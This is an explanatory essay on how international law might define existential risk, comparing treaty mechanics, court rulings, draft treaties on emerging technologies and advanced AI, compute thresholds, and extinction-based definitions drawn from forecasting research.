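# Defining existential risk in international law: extinction, lost potential and the list of recognised risks

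## What a legal definition of existential risk has to do

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or, on a wider definition, of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term, and researchers now apply it to threats including nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm that need not be permanent. Writers often set a threshold for that harm, usually the death of 10% of humanity. Both terms describe outcomes, while a hazard is something that could cause such an outcome, such as a pathogen, an asteroid or a weapon.

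International law deals with many of these hazards in separate treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, disease and climate. No general treaty on existential risk is in force, though several proposals exist. Anyone drafting one has to define which dangers it covers, and that wording will determine what governments owe one another.

### Treaties and their parts

A treaty is an agreement under international law that binds only the states that consent to it. A government usually signs the text first to signal that it intends to join, then ratifies it later, often after a vote in its parliament. A state that missed the signing can accede instead. A state that does none of these has no obligations under the treaty, however dangerous its conduct. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans nuclear weapons for its parties, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Anyone drafting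 an existential risk treaty faces the same problem, because a broad definition may protect fewer people than a narrow one if it deters the states with the largest arsenals or laboratories from joining.

Most treaties open with a preamble, which gives the reasons for the agreement. Next come a scope clause, which says what the treaty applies to, a definitions article, which says what its terms mean in that treaty alone, and then the duties. Technical details, such as a list of chemicals, often go into an annex, an attachment that the parties may be able to change more easily than the main text. Some treaties have an opt-out procedure for annex changes, so that a change binds every party that does not object within a set time. An amendment to the main text usually binds only the states that accept it.

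A framework convention sets aims and institutions but leaves nearly all the specific duties for later. The parties then negotiate further agreements, called protocols, that each state must join separately. *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, explains that the climate treaties work roughly this way. The 1992 framework convention aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 turned that aim into emission limits for the states listed in one of its annexes, and the 2015 Paris Agreement replaced fixed limits with targets that each state sets for itself. In July 2025 the three had 198, 192 and 195 parties respectively. Kyoto's last round of limits ran out in 2020 and the parties never agreed another, yet the Court considered the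 protocol still in force.

### What changes when a definition becomes law

A treaty's definition of existential risk determines who has a duty, what evidence proves it and who wins if two states disagree, whereas a scholar can adopt a definition for one article and drop it in the next.

Suppose a treaty requires its parties to report every existential risk on their territory and to admit inspectors. One state hosts a laboratory working on a pathogen that, on the worst estimates, could kill a fifth of the world's people if it escaped. A neighbour asks to send inspectors. Whether the host must admit them depends on how the treaty defines existential risk. If the treaty covers only dangers that could end the species, the host can lawfully refuse, because four fifths of humanity would survive. If it also covers permanent loss of humanity's potential, the neighbour has to show that the survivors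 would never recover, and there is almost no historical data on that. If the threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, the two states will dispute whose model produced the estimate and how probable an escape has to be.

There may also be no court able to rule on what the definition means, because international courts can hear a case only when the states involved have accepted their jurisdiction, commonly through a clause in the treaty. Otherwise each government interprets the definition for itself, and can interpret a vague one in its own favour.

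Climate change has different scientific and legal definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific assessment body, includes change from natural causes such as volcanic eruptions and solar cycles, while the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change covers only change that people cause, directly or indirectly. The International Court of Justice treated the two definitions as consistent for its purposes, which did no harm in a case about human emissions. The difference would matter in an existential risk treaty, because a clause limited to human causes would exclude asteroids and supervolcanoes.

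### How lawyers read treaty words

Under the basic rule in Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), an interpreter reads a treaty in good faith and gives its terms their ordinary meaning, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble and annexes. The interpreter also considers later agreements between the parties about what the text means and their consistent practice in applying it. If the parties intended a special meaning, that meaning prevails, and a definitions article is the surest way to show their intention. Article 32 lets the interpreter use the drafting records to confirm a reading, or to settle the meaning if it remains obscure.

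This method would be hard to apply to "existential risk" if a treaty left the term undefined, because people use it to mean different things. In everyday speech, a company or an industry can face an existential risk. The government of a low-lying island may use the term for a threat to the state's existence. Even writers on the subject use it inconsistently. E-International Relations' *Why Existential Risks Matter in International Relations* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's wide definition, which covers the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and in the next sentence explains it as human extinction. If the ordinary meaning didn't help, a judge would rely on the treaty's purpose, but "protecting humanity" can support almost any reading.

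The meaning of a treaty's terms can also change after states have signed it. Lawyers cite the International Court of Justice's *Dispute regarding Navigational and Related Rights (Costa Rica v. Nicaragua)* (2009) for this. An 1858 treaty left the San Juan River to Nicaragua but gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it *con objetos de comercio*. Nicaragua took the phrase to mean "with articles of commerce", so that Costa Rican boats could carry only goods. Costa Rica, which wanted to carry tourists, read it as "for the purposes of commerce".

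The Court applied the rule in Article 31 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention, and it sided with Costa Rica on the phrase. It then had to decide whether "commerce" included tourism, which nobody had in mind in 1858. The judges reasoned that when states use a generic term in a treaty meant to last a very long time or indefinitely, one should presume that they expected its meaning to evolve. They therefore gave "commerce" its present meaning, which includes carrying paying passengers. But the Court refused to extend the right to police vessels.

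"Existential risk" would be a generic term in a treaty meant to last. Under the 2009 reasoning, a technology that nobody had imagined when the treaty was signed could come within it through interpretation, without an amendment. That is attractive if the worst dangers are ones nobody has thought of yet, but much less so to a finance or defence ministry that wants to know what it is signing. The presumption that the term's meaning can evolve rests on what the parties intended, so they can override it in the text, for instance by covering only the risks that the treaty names.

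### No agreed meaning to borrow

Experts have not agreed on a definition of existential risk that drafters could adopt, as they often do with technical terms. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council commissioned a review of the field to inform a briefing note, *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023). In that review, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, Sundaram and Mani (2025) found several definitions of each term, none of them settled or universally adopted. They did see a "common-sense understanding" of the scale that researchers have in mind.

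Common sense does not settle how large a global catastrophe has to be. Sundaram and Mani report an early definition that starts at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. A later, widely used definition starts at the deaths of 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people today, and a third starts at 25%. Covid-19 killed 7 million people by the count they cite and perhaps 20 million by the highest estimates. On deaths alone, it meets the first threshold only if one accepts the higher estimates, and it falls far short of the other two.

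The review's working definition of existential risk covers hazards that could cause "extinction of humanity or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide". This is similar to the wider definition above but doesn't match it, since humanity could permanently lose its potential without society ever collapsing. The review is also inconsistent about how existential risks relate to global catastrophic risks. Its introduction treats existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks, but its working definition makes the two categories exclusive by describing global catastrophic risks as "less severe" than existential ones and allowing for recovery. This inconsistency is tolerable in a review, but if a treaty attached a duty to "global catastrophic risks", the second wording would exempt the worst dangers from it.

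Sundaram and Mani conclude that inconsistent terms can impede coordinated governance and response. The claim is plausible, but they give no case in which an argument over these definitions delayed anyone. The failures they describe have other causes. The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for verifying compliance, and governments acted largely on their own in the Covid-19 pandemic. Their stronger finding may be that international law has mostly functioned without the concept of existential risk. Institutions govern by type of hazard, and the rules on biological weapons cover a small attack as well as one that could kill billions.

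### The language of survival in existing law

States have nonetheless written about human survival in treaties for decades. The preamble to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty refers to the devastation that a nuclear war would bring upon "all mankind". In the preamble to the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, Latin American states described nuclear weapons as an attack on the integrity of the human species that might make the whole earth uninhabitable. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons refers to the weapons' "grave implications for human survival". None of these treaties needs to define survival, because their duties concern the weapons themselves. A non-nuclear state breaks the Non-Proliferation Treaty by acquiring a bomb, and nobody has to prove that the bomb endangers the species. The preambles can help settle the meaning of an ambiguous article, but they create no duties of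 their own.

The International Court of Justice has treated survival as legally relevant at least once, but it was considering the survival of a state rather than of humanity. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court found that their use would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict. It did not decide whether this applied in extreme self-defence, when a state's "very survival" was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on that passage, and the president's casting vote carried it.

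The most prominent recent use of the word "existential" is in the International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion. Its scientific background refers to the "urgent and existential threat" of climate change, and its closing remarks describe "an existential problem of planetary proportions" that imperils all forms of life. AFP's *Key points from the ICJ's historic climate decision* (2025) led with the second phrase. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, a lawyers' guide to the opinion, sets out the duties paragraph by paragraph and never uses the word.

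The guide's omission is fair, because no duty depended on what it left out. The International Court of Justice said that under customary law a state must act once there is a risk of *significant* harm to the environment, a far lower threshold than existential risk. Whether a risk is significant depends on both the probability and the severity of the harm. The more probable and serious the harm, the more care a state must take. A state may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to wait, and it fails in its duty if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks". The Court held states to a "stringent" standard on climate, but it based this on the scientific evidence and on the universal and urgent character of the risk. The operative clause, where the judges give their formal answers, does not contain the word "existential".

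Severity did affect the reasoning, since more severe harm raises the standard of care, but it did so on a sliding scale with no threshold. A treaty that created special duties for existential risks would set a threshold, and those duties would apply only to risks that crossed it. The existing duty also concerns harm to the environment, and it is unclear how far it covers a laboratory pathogen or an AI system. A treaty could therefore add to existing law, but its drafters would have little precedent for the term they were defining and would have to answer five questions.

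1. What outcome? An extinction threshold covers only dangers that could end the human species. A curtailment threshold adds outcomes in which people survive but humanity's future is permanently and drastically reduced. A drafter can also go lower, to a number of deaths or some other harm that someone can measure.

2. How likely? Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, ask only for "plausible pathways" to the outcome. The international network that watches for asteroids uses a figure: it began sharing warnings with governments when the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth passed 1%.

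3. How soon? A treaty may reserve its strongest duties for an acute threat, one that is near in time or near the last chance of preventing it. Some definitions of biological catastrophe require the disaster to be sudden, which could leave out a slow epidemic of a chronic disease.

4. A list or a definition? A closed list covers the risks it names until the parties formally change it. A general definition covers any risk that meets its criteria, named or not. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 gives examples, from pandemics to supervolcanoes, and Sundaram and Mani could not tell how Congress had chosen them.

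5. Who decides? Somebody has to make the finding that serves as the trigger, the event that brings a duty or power into operation. Rhodes and Kemp found no central body with the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or to coordinate the response to them, so a treaty would have to create one or give the job to an institution built for something else.

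## Draft treaties and how they define the danger

Lawyers, researchers and campaigners have proposed several treaties on existential risk, and some have drafted theirs article by article. The broader proposals would cover any threat to humanity, or several technologies. The rest deal only with advanced AI and define their scope mainly by the computing power used to train a system.

### One treaty for several technologies

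In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies Through International Law* (2013), Grant Wilson, a lawyer at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, proposed a single treaty for bioengineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. Wilson argued that existing treaties left countries more or less free to develop these technologies without practical safeguards.

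Wilson defines an existential risk as one that could cause human extinction or a severe and permanent reduction in the quality of human life on Earth. This is a curtailment threshold, but it measures quality of life instead of potential. A world that stayed as comfortable as today's forever but never developed further would have lost potential without meeting his test. His article also gives two other definitions. The abstract describes existential harm as severe, permanent damage to the Earth, and a later passage requires a "terminal (i.e. fatal) intensity", which is hard to reconcile with including risks that would leave people alive in worse conditions.

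These differences would have little practical effect, because Wilson applies the same rules to global catastrophic risks, which he defines as risks of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. He illustrates the scale with another writer's figures, under which an event that killed 10,000 people would not qualify but one that killed 10 million would. Since he treats every existential risk as a global catastrophic risk too, the lower threshold determines what the treaty covers, and a laboratory pathogen that might kill a fifth of humanity would easily meet it.

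The danger must also come from an emerging technology. This excludes natural hazards and nuclear war, although Wilson counts nuclear war as an existential risk. He groups the three technologies in one treaty because he expects them to merge. One of his examples is a weapon that uses a nanoparticle to release a lethal engineered organism when it detects certain genetic traits in a person's DNA. If each technology had its own treaty, states could dispute which one governed such a weapon.

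Wilson does not require the danger to be near. He thought only bioengineering posed an immediate risk in 2013, citing the H5N1 bird flu virus, which scientists had engineered in 2011 to spread easily among ferrets. He expected the risks from nanotechnology and AI to come later, but would have covered all three from the start.

Wilson's test of likelihood rests on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious hazard before the science is certain. He would oblige states to act, whereas the UN climate convention only discourages them from using uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Duties would begin once the available data showed "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk exceeded an acceptable level, and anyone who wanted to continue with the technology would then have to rebut the concern. Where nobody can estimate a risk's probability, he suggests requiring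 low-cost precautions against an extremely bad worst case, however unlikely. His example is an approved failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controls weapons.

This low bar suits dangers that have never occurred and so have no frequency data. But much depends on what level of risk is "acceptable", which Wilson leaves to a body of experts from science, law, government and civil society, who would have to take public opinion into account. The body would have regulatory powers like those of the US Environmental Protection Agency, including permits and bans, though the parties could vote to override it. It would also settle narrower definitions, such as which laboratories are dangerous enough to register and which DNA sequences synthesis machines should be blocked from making.

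To bring a new technology under the treaty, the experts would draft a resolution. If a simple or two-thirds majority of the parties approved it, it would bind them all, including those that voted against it. Wilson's model is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The power he cites there is narrower, because it only lets a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on substances that the protocol already controls. Wilson gives no example of states letting a majority add a whole technology over the objections of the countries that lead in it.

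Wilson also wants special courts, domestic or international, because ordinary courts struggled with lawsuits to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. US federal courts generally expect scientific evidence to be testable and widely accepted, but nobody can safely test a claim that an experiment would end the world. Judges in the special courts would have to consider minority scientific opinions, testable or not. For some activities, the technology's proponent would have to prove that the risk was acceptable.

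In a companion piece, *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, Wilson and Baum (2013) consider where governments could negotiate such a treaty. They add geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) and describe catastrophes in which millions or even billions of people die. They offer no legal definition, but show that a broad scope makes it harder to find a forum. Geoengineering and AI lie outside the public health mandate of the World Health Organization, and an engineered virus or AI seems to lie outside that of the UN Environment Programme. They conclude that a new international body might be the best option, though a treaty on pathogens alone would not need one.

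### A treaty on any threat to all human life

*The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks* (Kohler, 2020) sets a higher threshold, human extinction, and does not limit the treaty to technology. Manfred Kohler, the founder of the Regulatory Institute, wrote the essay for The Regulatory Review during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. He calls a virus that kills everyone it infects an existential risk because it would threaten all human life on the planet. The threshold applies to both natural and human-made hazards, so a meteorite could meet it.

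Kohler's treaty has four elements:

- A panel of experts, or of the parties' representatives, identifies urgent existential risks by a qualified majority, meaning some share larger than half.
- Each party must counter those risks on its own territory.
- A party that cannot do so alone must seek help from the others.
- If a party refuses to act, the others may take all necessary lawful action to compel it.

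He sets no minimum probability. "Urgent" refers to how fast the cost of acting rises, or to a risk that is about to become unmanageable. Climate change is his main example of an urgent risk, though he accepts that people dispute whether it is existential. He also leaves open whether experts or governments should vote. A panel of scientists might reject climate change because it is unlikely to kill everyone, while a conference of governments might approve it because many of their countries already suffer from it. Without a list of risks or a test of likelihood, the treaty would in practice cover whatever the majority voted for.

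Kohler recognises that existing international law conflicts with both the duty to seek help and the power to compel. A new treaty also cannot override an older one unless all the older treaty's parties agree. He therefore proposes an "existential risk sanction clause", which states would add whenever they amended an agreement on any subject. It would allow them to suspend their obligations to a party that failed to act against an urgent existential risk. If some parties refused the clause, the rest would rescind the agreement and conclude a new one without them. A single major power could spread the clause through its own agreements. Kohler thinks the threat of sanctions might change behaviour even before the main treaty took effect.

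Until the main treaty took effect, there would be no panel to identify urgent risks, and Kohler doesn't say who would do so instead. A government could suspend a trade or fisheries agreement on its own judgement that its partner was neglecting an existential risk. To prevent this, the clause would need either its own precise definition of existential risk or a named body to decide whether a state was neglecting one.

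The Regulatory Institute has also produced a draft Convention on Existential Risks and has invited others to campaign for it. It gives five reasons for preferring a general convention to the current patchwork:

1. New existential risks can emerge at any time, while treaties take years to negotiate. A general convention would already be in place.
2. States could use the same mechanisms across different sectors, which would be more efficient.
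3. Some risks may fall on the border between existing treaties, or combine several hazards.
4. Existing treaties deal with ordinary risks and give great weight to sovereignty. States might accept more invasive measures if the existence of humankind were at stake.
5. Some places are beyond the effective control of any state. A laboratory could operate on a ship on the high seas under a weak state's flag, and modern gene editing does not need a large facility.

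The first and third reasons are the best arguments for a general definition, but they conflict with the fourth. A government might admit inspectors to deal with a danger that could end the species, but a definition wide enough to cover borderline and unforeseen risks gives it less assurance that inspectors will come only for such dangers. The efficiency argument is weaker, since tracking an asteroid and inspecting a laboratory have little in common. The fifth reason identifies a real gap, but a treaty on pathogens alone could fill much of it.

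### Treaties on advanced AI

The AI proposals rely mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic steps used to train an AI system, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Systems trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so a treaty can prohibit training above a given number of operations without defining the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a full draft treaty in fourteen articles. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of its models, the draft opens with a warning of catastrophe for all humanity. It ranks the risks of AI at least as high as those of nuclear war and uncontrolled pandemics. Miotti mentions extinction in his introduction to the draft but not in the treaty itself.

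Miotti's draft treaty would require states to regulate AI systems above 10²¹ FLOP and prohibit those above 10²⁴, whatever the probability or timing of any harm. It would also ban human-level AI, superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous" systems, however little compute they used. The definitions article doesn't define "highly dangerous", only "dangerous", which covers any system that poses "severe global or national security risks". This catch-all makes the treaty's coverage depend partly on the harm a system could cause, with a threshold far below extinction, but the treaty doesn't assign anyone to apply that test. An AI hacking tool that threatened one country's power grid might qualify.

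The draft is also unclear about who can change the thresholds. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper threshold, but Miotti includes no voting rule. He gives the power to adjust both thresholds to an international agency, but the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create it. If those talks failed, the treaty would have no working procedure for revising limits that its text describes as "imperfect proxies".

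In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" that combines a compute threshold with a judgement about harm. It is a list of provisions, without a preamble or articles. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would examine each system above the threshold during its development. If they found an unacceptable risk, states would have to make sure the developer paused.

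The proposal does not define "unacceptable", though the institutes could ask developers to prove that risks stay below numerical limits, as is done in other dangerous industries. The warnings that motivate the proposal concern the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity", but the power to pause would apply much more widely, to loss of control, other malfunctions and malicious use. Scholefield and colleagues count bias as a malfunction and fake content as misuse. They exclude harm to the labour market, the environment and global equality.

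The same institutes would set the compute threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it. They could act faster than a conference of governments. But the proposal has no rule for what happens if the institutes disagree. China, whose participation Scholefield and colleagues consider essential, also had no official institute of this kind when they wrote.

Only one of these AI proposals names extinction in its preamble. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), its primary purpose is to reduce the risk of human extinction from artificial superintelligence. Article I prohibits the parties from developing or deploying such a system. Other articles add limits that inspectors can check:

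- Training above 10²² FLOP requires monitoring, and training above 10²⁴ is prohibited.
- Post-training, the further training of an existing model, has a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP.
- States must move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, roughly 500,000 dollars' worth of hardware in 2025, into monitored facilities.
- States must also control or ban research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

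A technical body would update the thresholds and most of the definitions, but an executive council could veto its decisions. The council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and would decide unanimously. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general could change key thresholds for up to thirty days without the council's approval. Fundamental changes would need an amendment, which the council would have to approve by consensus.

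Outside the preamble, extinction has a direct effect only on the draft treaty's secrecy rule. The technical body would test new models and keep the details secret unless the director-general thought that releasing them was necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction from advanced AI. The strongest measures depend instead on credible evidence that a state or other actor is trying to develop superintelligence. Parties could then impose sanctions and, as a last resort, take targeted cyber or military action.

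When MIRI wrote the ban, it judged that superintelligence projects were likely to kill everyone, so nobody would have to show this for a particular project. The notes to *Article I* of a related draft accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compare the danger from a single superintelligence to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. A state that joined would be accepting such an estimate, and could not defend a superintelligence project by arguing that it was safe.

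### Regulating a technology or an outcome

The main advantage of regulating a technology is that nobody has to prove how likely an unprecedented disaster is. Scholefield and colleagues explain that advanced AI needs specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so authorities can trace the hardware and estimate how much compute a developer has used. A government can also tell in advance whether its plans are lawful, whereas under Kohler's treaty it would have to wait for a vote. States can accept the same limit for different reasons, such as fear of human extinction or a wish to avoid an arms race.

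Compute is only a rough guide to danger. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed international proposals whose lowest regulatory thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵, and a US executive order under President Biden used 10²⁶. None of these figures is based on an agreed definition of the harm.

A compute limit can also cover too much or too little. By 2025, according to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, over ten times the level at which MIRI and Miotti would prohibit training. None of those models had caused a global catastrophe. Supporters of a low limit can reply that it needs a safety margin because nobody knows where the danger begins. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a dangerous system may eventually fall below the limit. Some researchers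 cited by Scholefield and colleagues would revise thresholds every couple of months, far more often than treaty conferences usually meet.

Measuring what a system can do would address the concern more directly, but it is harder. PauseAI, a campaign group, includes expected capabilities in its proposed threshold and admits that they are difficult to predict before training. Tests on a finished model can also be ambiguous, because a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

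*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs and Clare, proposes a framework convention with thresholds of "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk. These would tie the rules more closely to the harm, but states would again have to agree on how to measure that harm.

Even under a treaty that limits compute, the parties may eventually have to define the danger. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers when they should relax such a limit. To judge whether the danger has passed, they need to agree on what it was, and their concerns could range from extinction and engineered pandemics to military instability and unemployment. Finke finds that the more accurately a condition for relaxing the limit tracks the true level of risk, the harder it generally is to verify. Everyone can verify a fixed expiry date, for example, but reaching that date does not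 show that AI has become safe.

Past treaties offer little guidance on when restrictions should end. Finke examined agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most dealt instead with a state that wanted to leave before the treaty had achieved its goal. Finke recommends a fixed period of restriction, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for safe development. States could then adopt a limit without first agreeing on the outcome they fear, but the organisation would have to resolve that disagreement later.

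The main drawback of regulating one technology is that the treaty leaves out every other hazard. An AI treaty does nothing about asteroids or supervolcanoes, and would affect an engineered pathogen only if its makers used an AI system that the treaty covered. Wilson's proposal is a compromise that names technologies, sets an outcome test for each and allows more to be added by vote. It covers more hazards, but his experts would have to judge likelihood and harm, which a compute limit mostly avoids.

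The table compares the proposals on the five drafting questions. An empty cell means that the proposal gives no answer.

| Proposal | What outcome? | How likely? | How soon? | List or definition? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Serious global damage to human well-being, up to extinction | "Reasonable grounds for concern"; for some worst cases, any likelihood if precautions are cheap | Immediate and future risks | Three technologies, with power to add more | Expert body; a vote of the parties to add a technology |
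| Wilson and Baum | Millions or billions of deaths | | | Four technologies | |
| Kohler | Threat to all human life | | Urgent risks only | General definition | Qualified majority of experts or of the parties' representatives |
| Regulatory Institute's reasons for a convention | Threat to the existence of humankind | | New risks may emerge at any time | General definition | |
| Miotti | Catastrophe for all humankind in the preamble; severe security risks in the catch-all | | | Compute thresholds, named types of AI and a catch-all | Yearly conference reviews the upper threshold; a future agency adjusts both |
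| Scholefield and colleagues | "Unacceptable" risk | Numerical limits possible | | Compute threshold, then a judgement on each model | AI safety institutes |
| MIRI | Human extinction, in the preamble | | | Ban on superintelligence, with limits on compute, chips and research | Technical body, subject to veto by a council of the US and China |

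## Human extinction as the threshold

Kohler's proposed treaty uses an extinction threshold, and a 2022 US statute defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction. The word "extinction" still needs a definition, because a drafter has to decide how few survivors would amount to extinction and who counts as human.

### What counts as extinction

On the strictest reading, extinction means that no human being is alive. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that this will happen eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will become unable to support life. She therefore limits the definition to "premature" extinction. In a treaty, that word would lead to argument about how long humanity ought to last, and a fixed period of years would be easier to apply.

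A threshold of zero survivors is also awkward. If 200 people survived on an island, the species would still exist, but it might die out within a few generations for lack of genetic diversity. The Forecasting Research Institute faced this problem in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, estimated the chances of various disasters. According to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, it asked whether AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000".

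Forecasters need a number like this because they can compare their estimates only if they are predicting the same event. If one counted the 200 islanders as survival and another counted them as extinction, they would give different probabilities even if they agreed about what would happen. A question by the user lbiii (2024) on Metaculus, another forecasting site, also uses 5,000.

Any such number is partly arbitrary. *Endangering humanity*, by the political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017), cites estimates that *Homo sapiens* once numbered only 2,000 to 5,000 people, so the tournament's rule might have classed our ancestors as extinct. Yet the rule would not count 50,000 people as extinct if they could no longer grow food and were dying out. Classing a small group of survivors as extinct does little harm in a treaty, since few governments would want a duty to lapse because 4,000 people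 might survive the disaster. A drafter could cover the larger, dying group by extending the definition to any population that can no longer sustain itself.

For a later study, the institute tried to define a collapse from which survivors could never recover. In a forum reply collected in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, the institute's Josh Rosenberg explains that "unrecoverable collapse" could mean a population below 1 million for at least a million years. This definition gives forecasters a common event to predict, but no court could ever confirm that the event had occurred.

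The definition must also account for successors to humanity. Greaves argues that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe if our descendants evolve into another species, or if machines with the same morally important qualities replace us. For an extinction-based definition, she prefers the wording "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Under that wording, an AI that killed everyone would not have caused an existential catastrophe if it was intelligent and sentient. Few governments would sign a treaty with that exception, and there is no agreed test for machine sentience.

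The tournament's definition of "human" suits a treaty better. Bridget Williams, who wrote up its questions on humanity's future, reports that it covers biological creatures that pass any one of three tests: they descend from the people of 2022 through a chain of live births, they could have viable offspring with those people, or at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors would identify them as *Homo*. Genetically altered descendants would count as human, but machines would not. A treaty could keep the first two tests and have a real panel apply the third.

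McKinnon imagines a case in which most people freely choose to have no children, bringing humanity near extinction within a century. A general duty to prevent extinction would seem to require governments to interfere with that choice. A drafter could avoid this by covering only extinction that results from deaths or an involuntary loss of fertility.

### The case for a strict threshold

Supporters of an extinction threshold can argue that it is factual, because an observer could establish whether anyone was alive without judging whether their lives were worth living. Rosenberg's team originally wanted something closer to Toby Ord's wide definition, but struggled to find satisfactory criteria for lost potential or for an "unrecoverable dystopia". The advantage is smaller in a treaty, which has to operate before an extinction happens. States would still argue over forecasts, although they would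 at least agree that the outcome in question was extinction.

The threshold is also fairly neutral between views of the good life. A liberal democracy, a one-party state and a theocracy disagree about what humanity should become, but they can join a treaty against extinction without settling the matter. Their citizens may well agree that extinction should be prevented. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, ran five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, and found that participants considered preventing extinction a priority that deserved far more of society's resources.

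The neutrality has limits. Greaves lists several moral views on which premature extinction might not be very bad, or bad at all. Some philosophers doubt that failing to create future people harms anyone. Others give much more weight to preventing suffering than to adding happiness, or think that other animals would be better off without us. These are serious positions in philosophy, but a treaty needs only the consent of governments, and it is hard to name a government that holds one of them.

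Extinction would also be a loss for every state, including the one that caused it, so rival states have a common interest in a treaty against it. A government that expected to rule a permanent world dictatorship, however, might not want to prohibit one. Even a common interest doesn't guarantee cooperation. People can knowingly continue a harmful activity when each of them gains from it and bears only part of the damage, as has happened with climate change.

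Finally, the extinction threshold is hard to stretch to cover other threats. A government could claim that a foreign ideology or a trade embargo threatened humanity's potential, but it would struggle to show that either would leave nobody alive. The word "could" weakens this limit, because a long enough chain of assumptions can connect almost anything to extinction. The treaty would therefore also need a test of likelihood.

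Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, give a different reason for this definition. They found that both sides of the AI debate used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, while mostly discussing extinction. They accept that the philosophical literature uses the term more broadly, but propose understanding existential risk primarily as the risk of human extinction. Their argument rests on usage in one debate, so it might help a lawyer interpret an AI treaty that left the term undefined, but it gives states no reason to choose that threshold for nuclear war or disease.

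### What the threshold leaves out

Few hazards have a known route to killing everyone. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the research on the main candidates. In one model it cites, a nuclear war between the United States and Russia kills over 5 billion people, mostly because smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail, and about 3 billion survive. Another team predicts less smoke and a milder effect.

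He reports that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low, while Luke Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the worst cases. He concludes in *Extinction of the human species* that it is unclear how plausible nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage are as causes of extinction.

The tournament's forecasts show how much the estimated risk depends on the threshold. The table gives the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100, as Hadshar reports them. The institute collected the pathogen figures in a separate survey after the tournament. The last column divides the extinction estimate by the catastrophe estimate.

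| Hazard | 10% of humanity dies within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |

Nuclear weapons rank first as a cause of catastrophe, the lower threshold, and AI ranks first as a cause of extinction. The tournament's AI experts gave much higher figures for AI, 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction. None of these numbers is reliable enough to put in a treaty. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely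 events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk, so track records do not show whom to believe.

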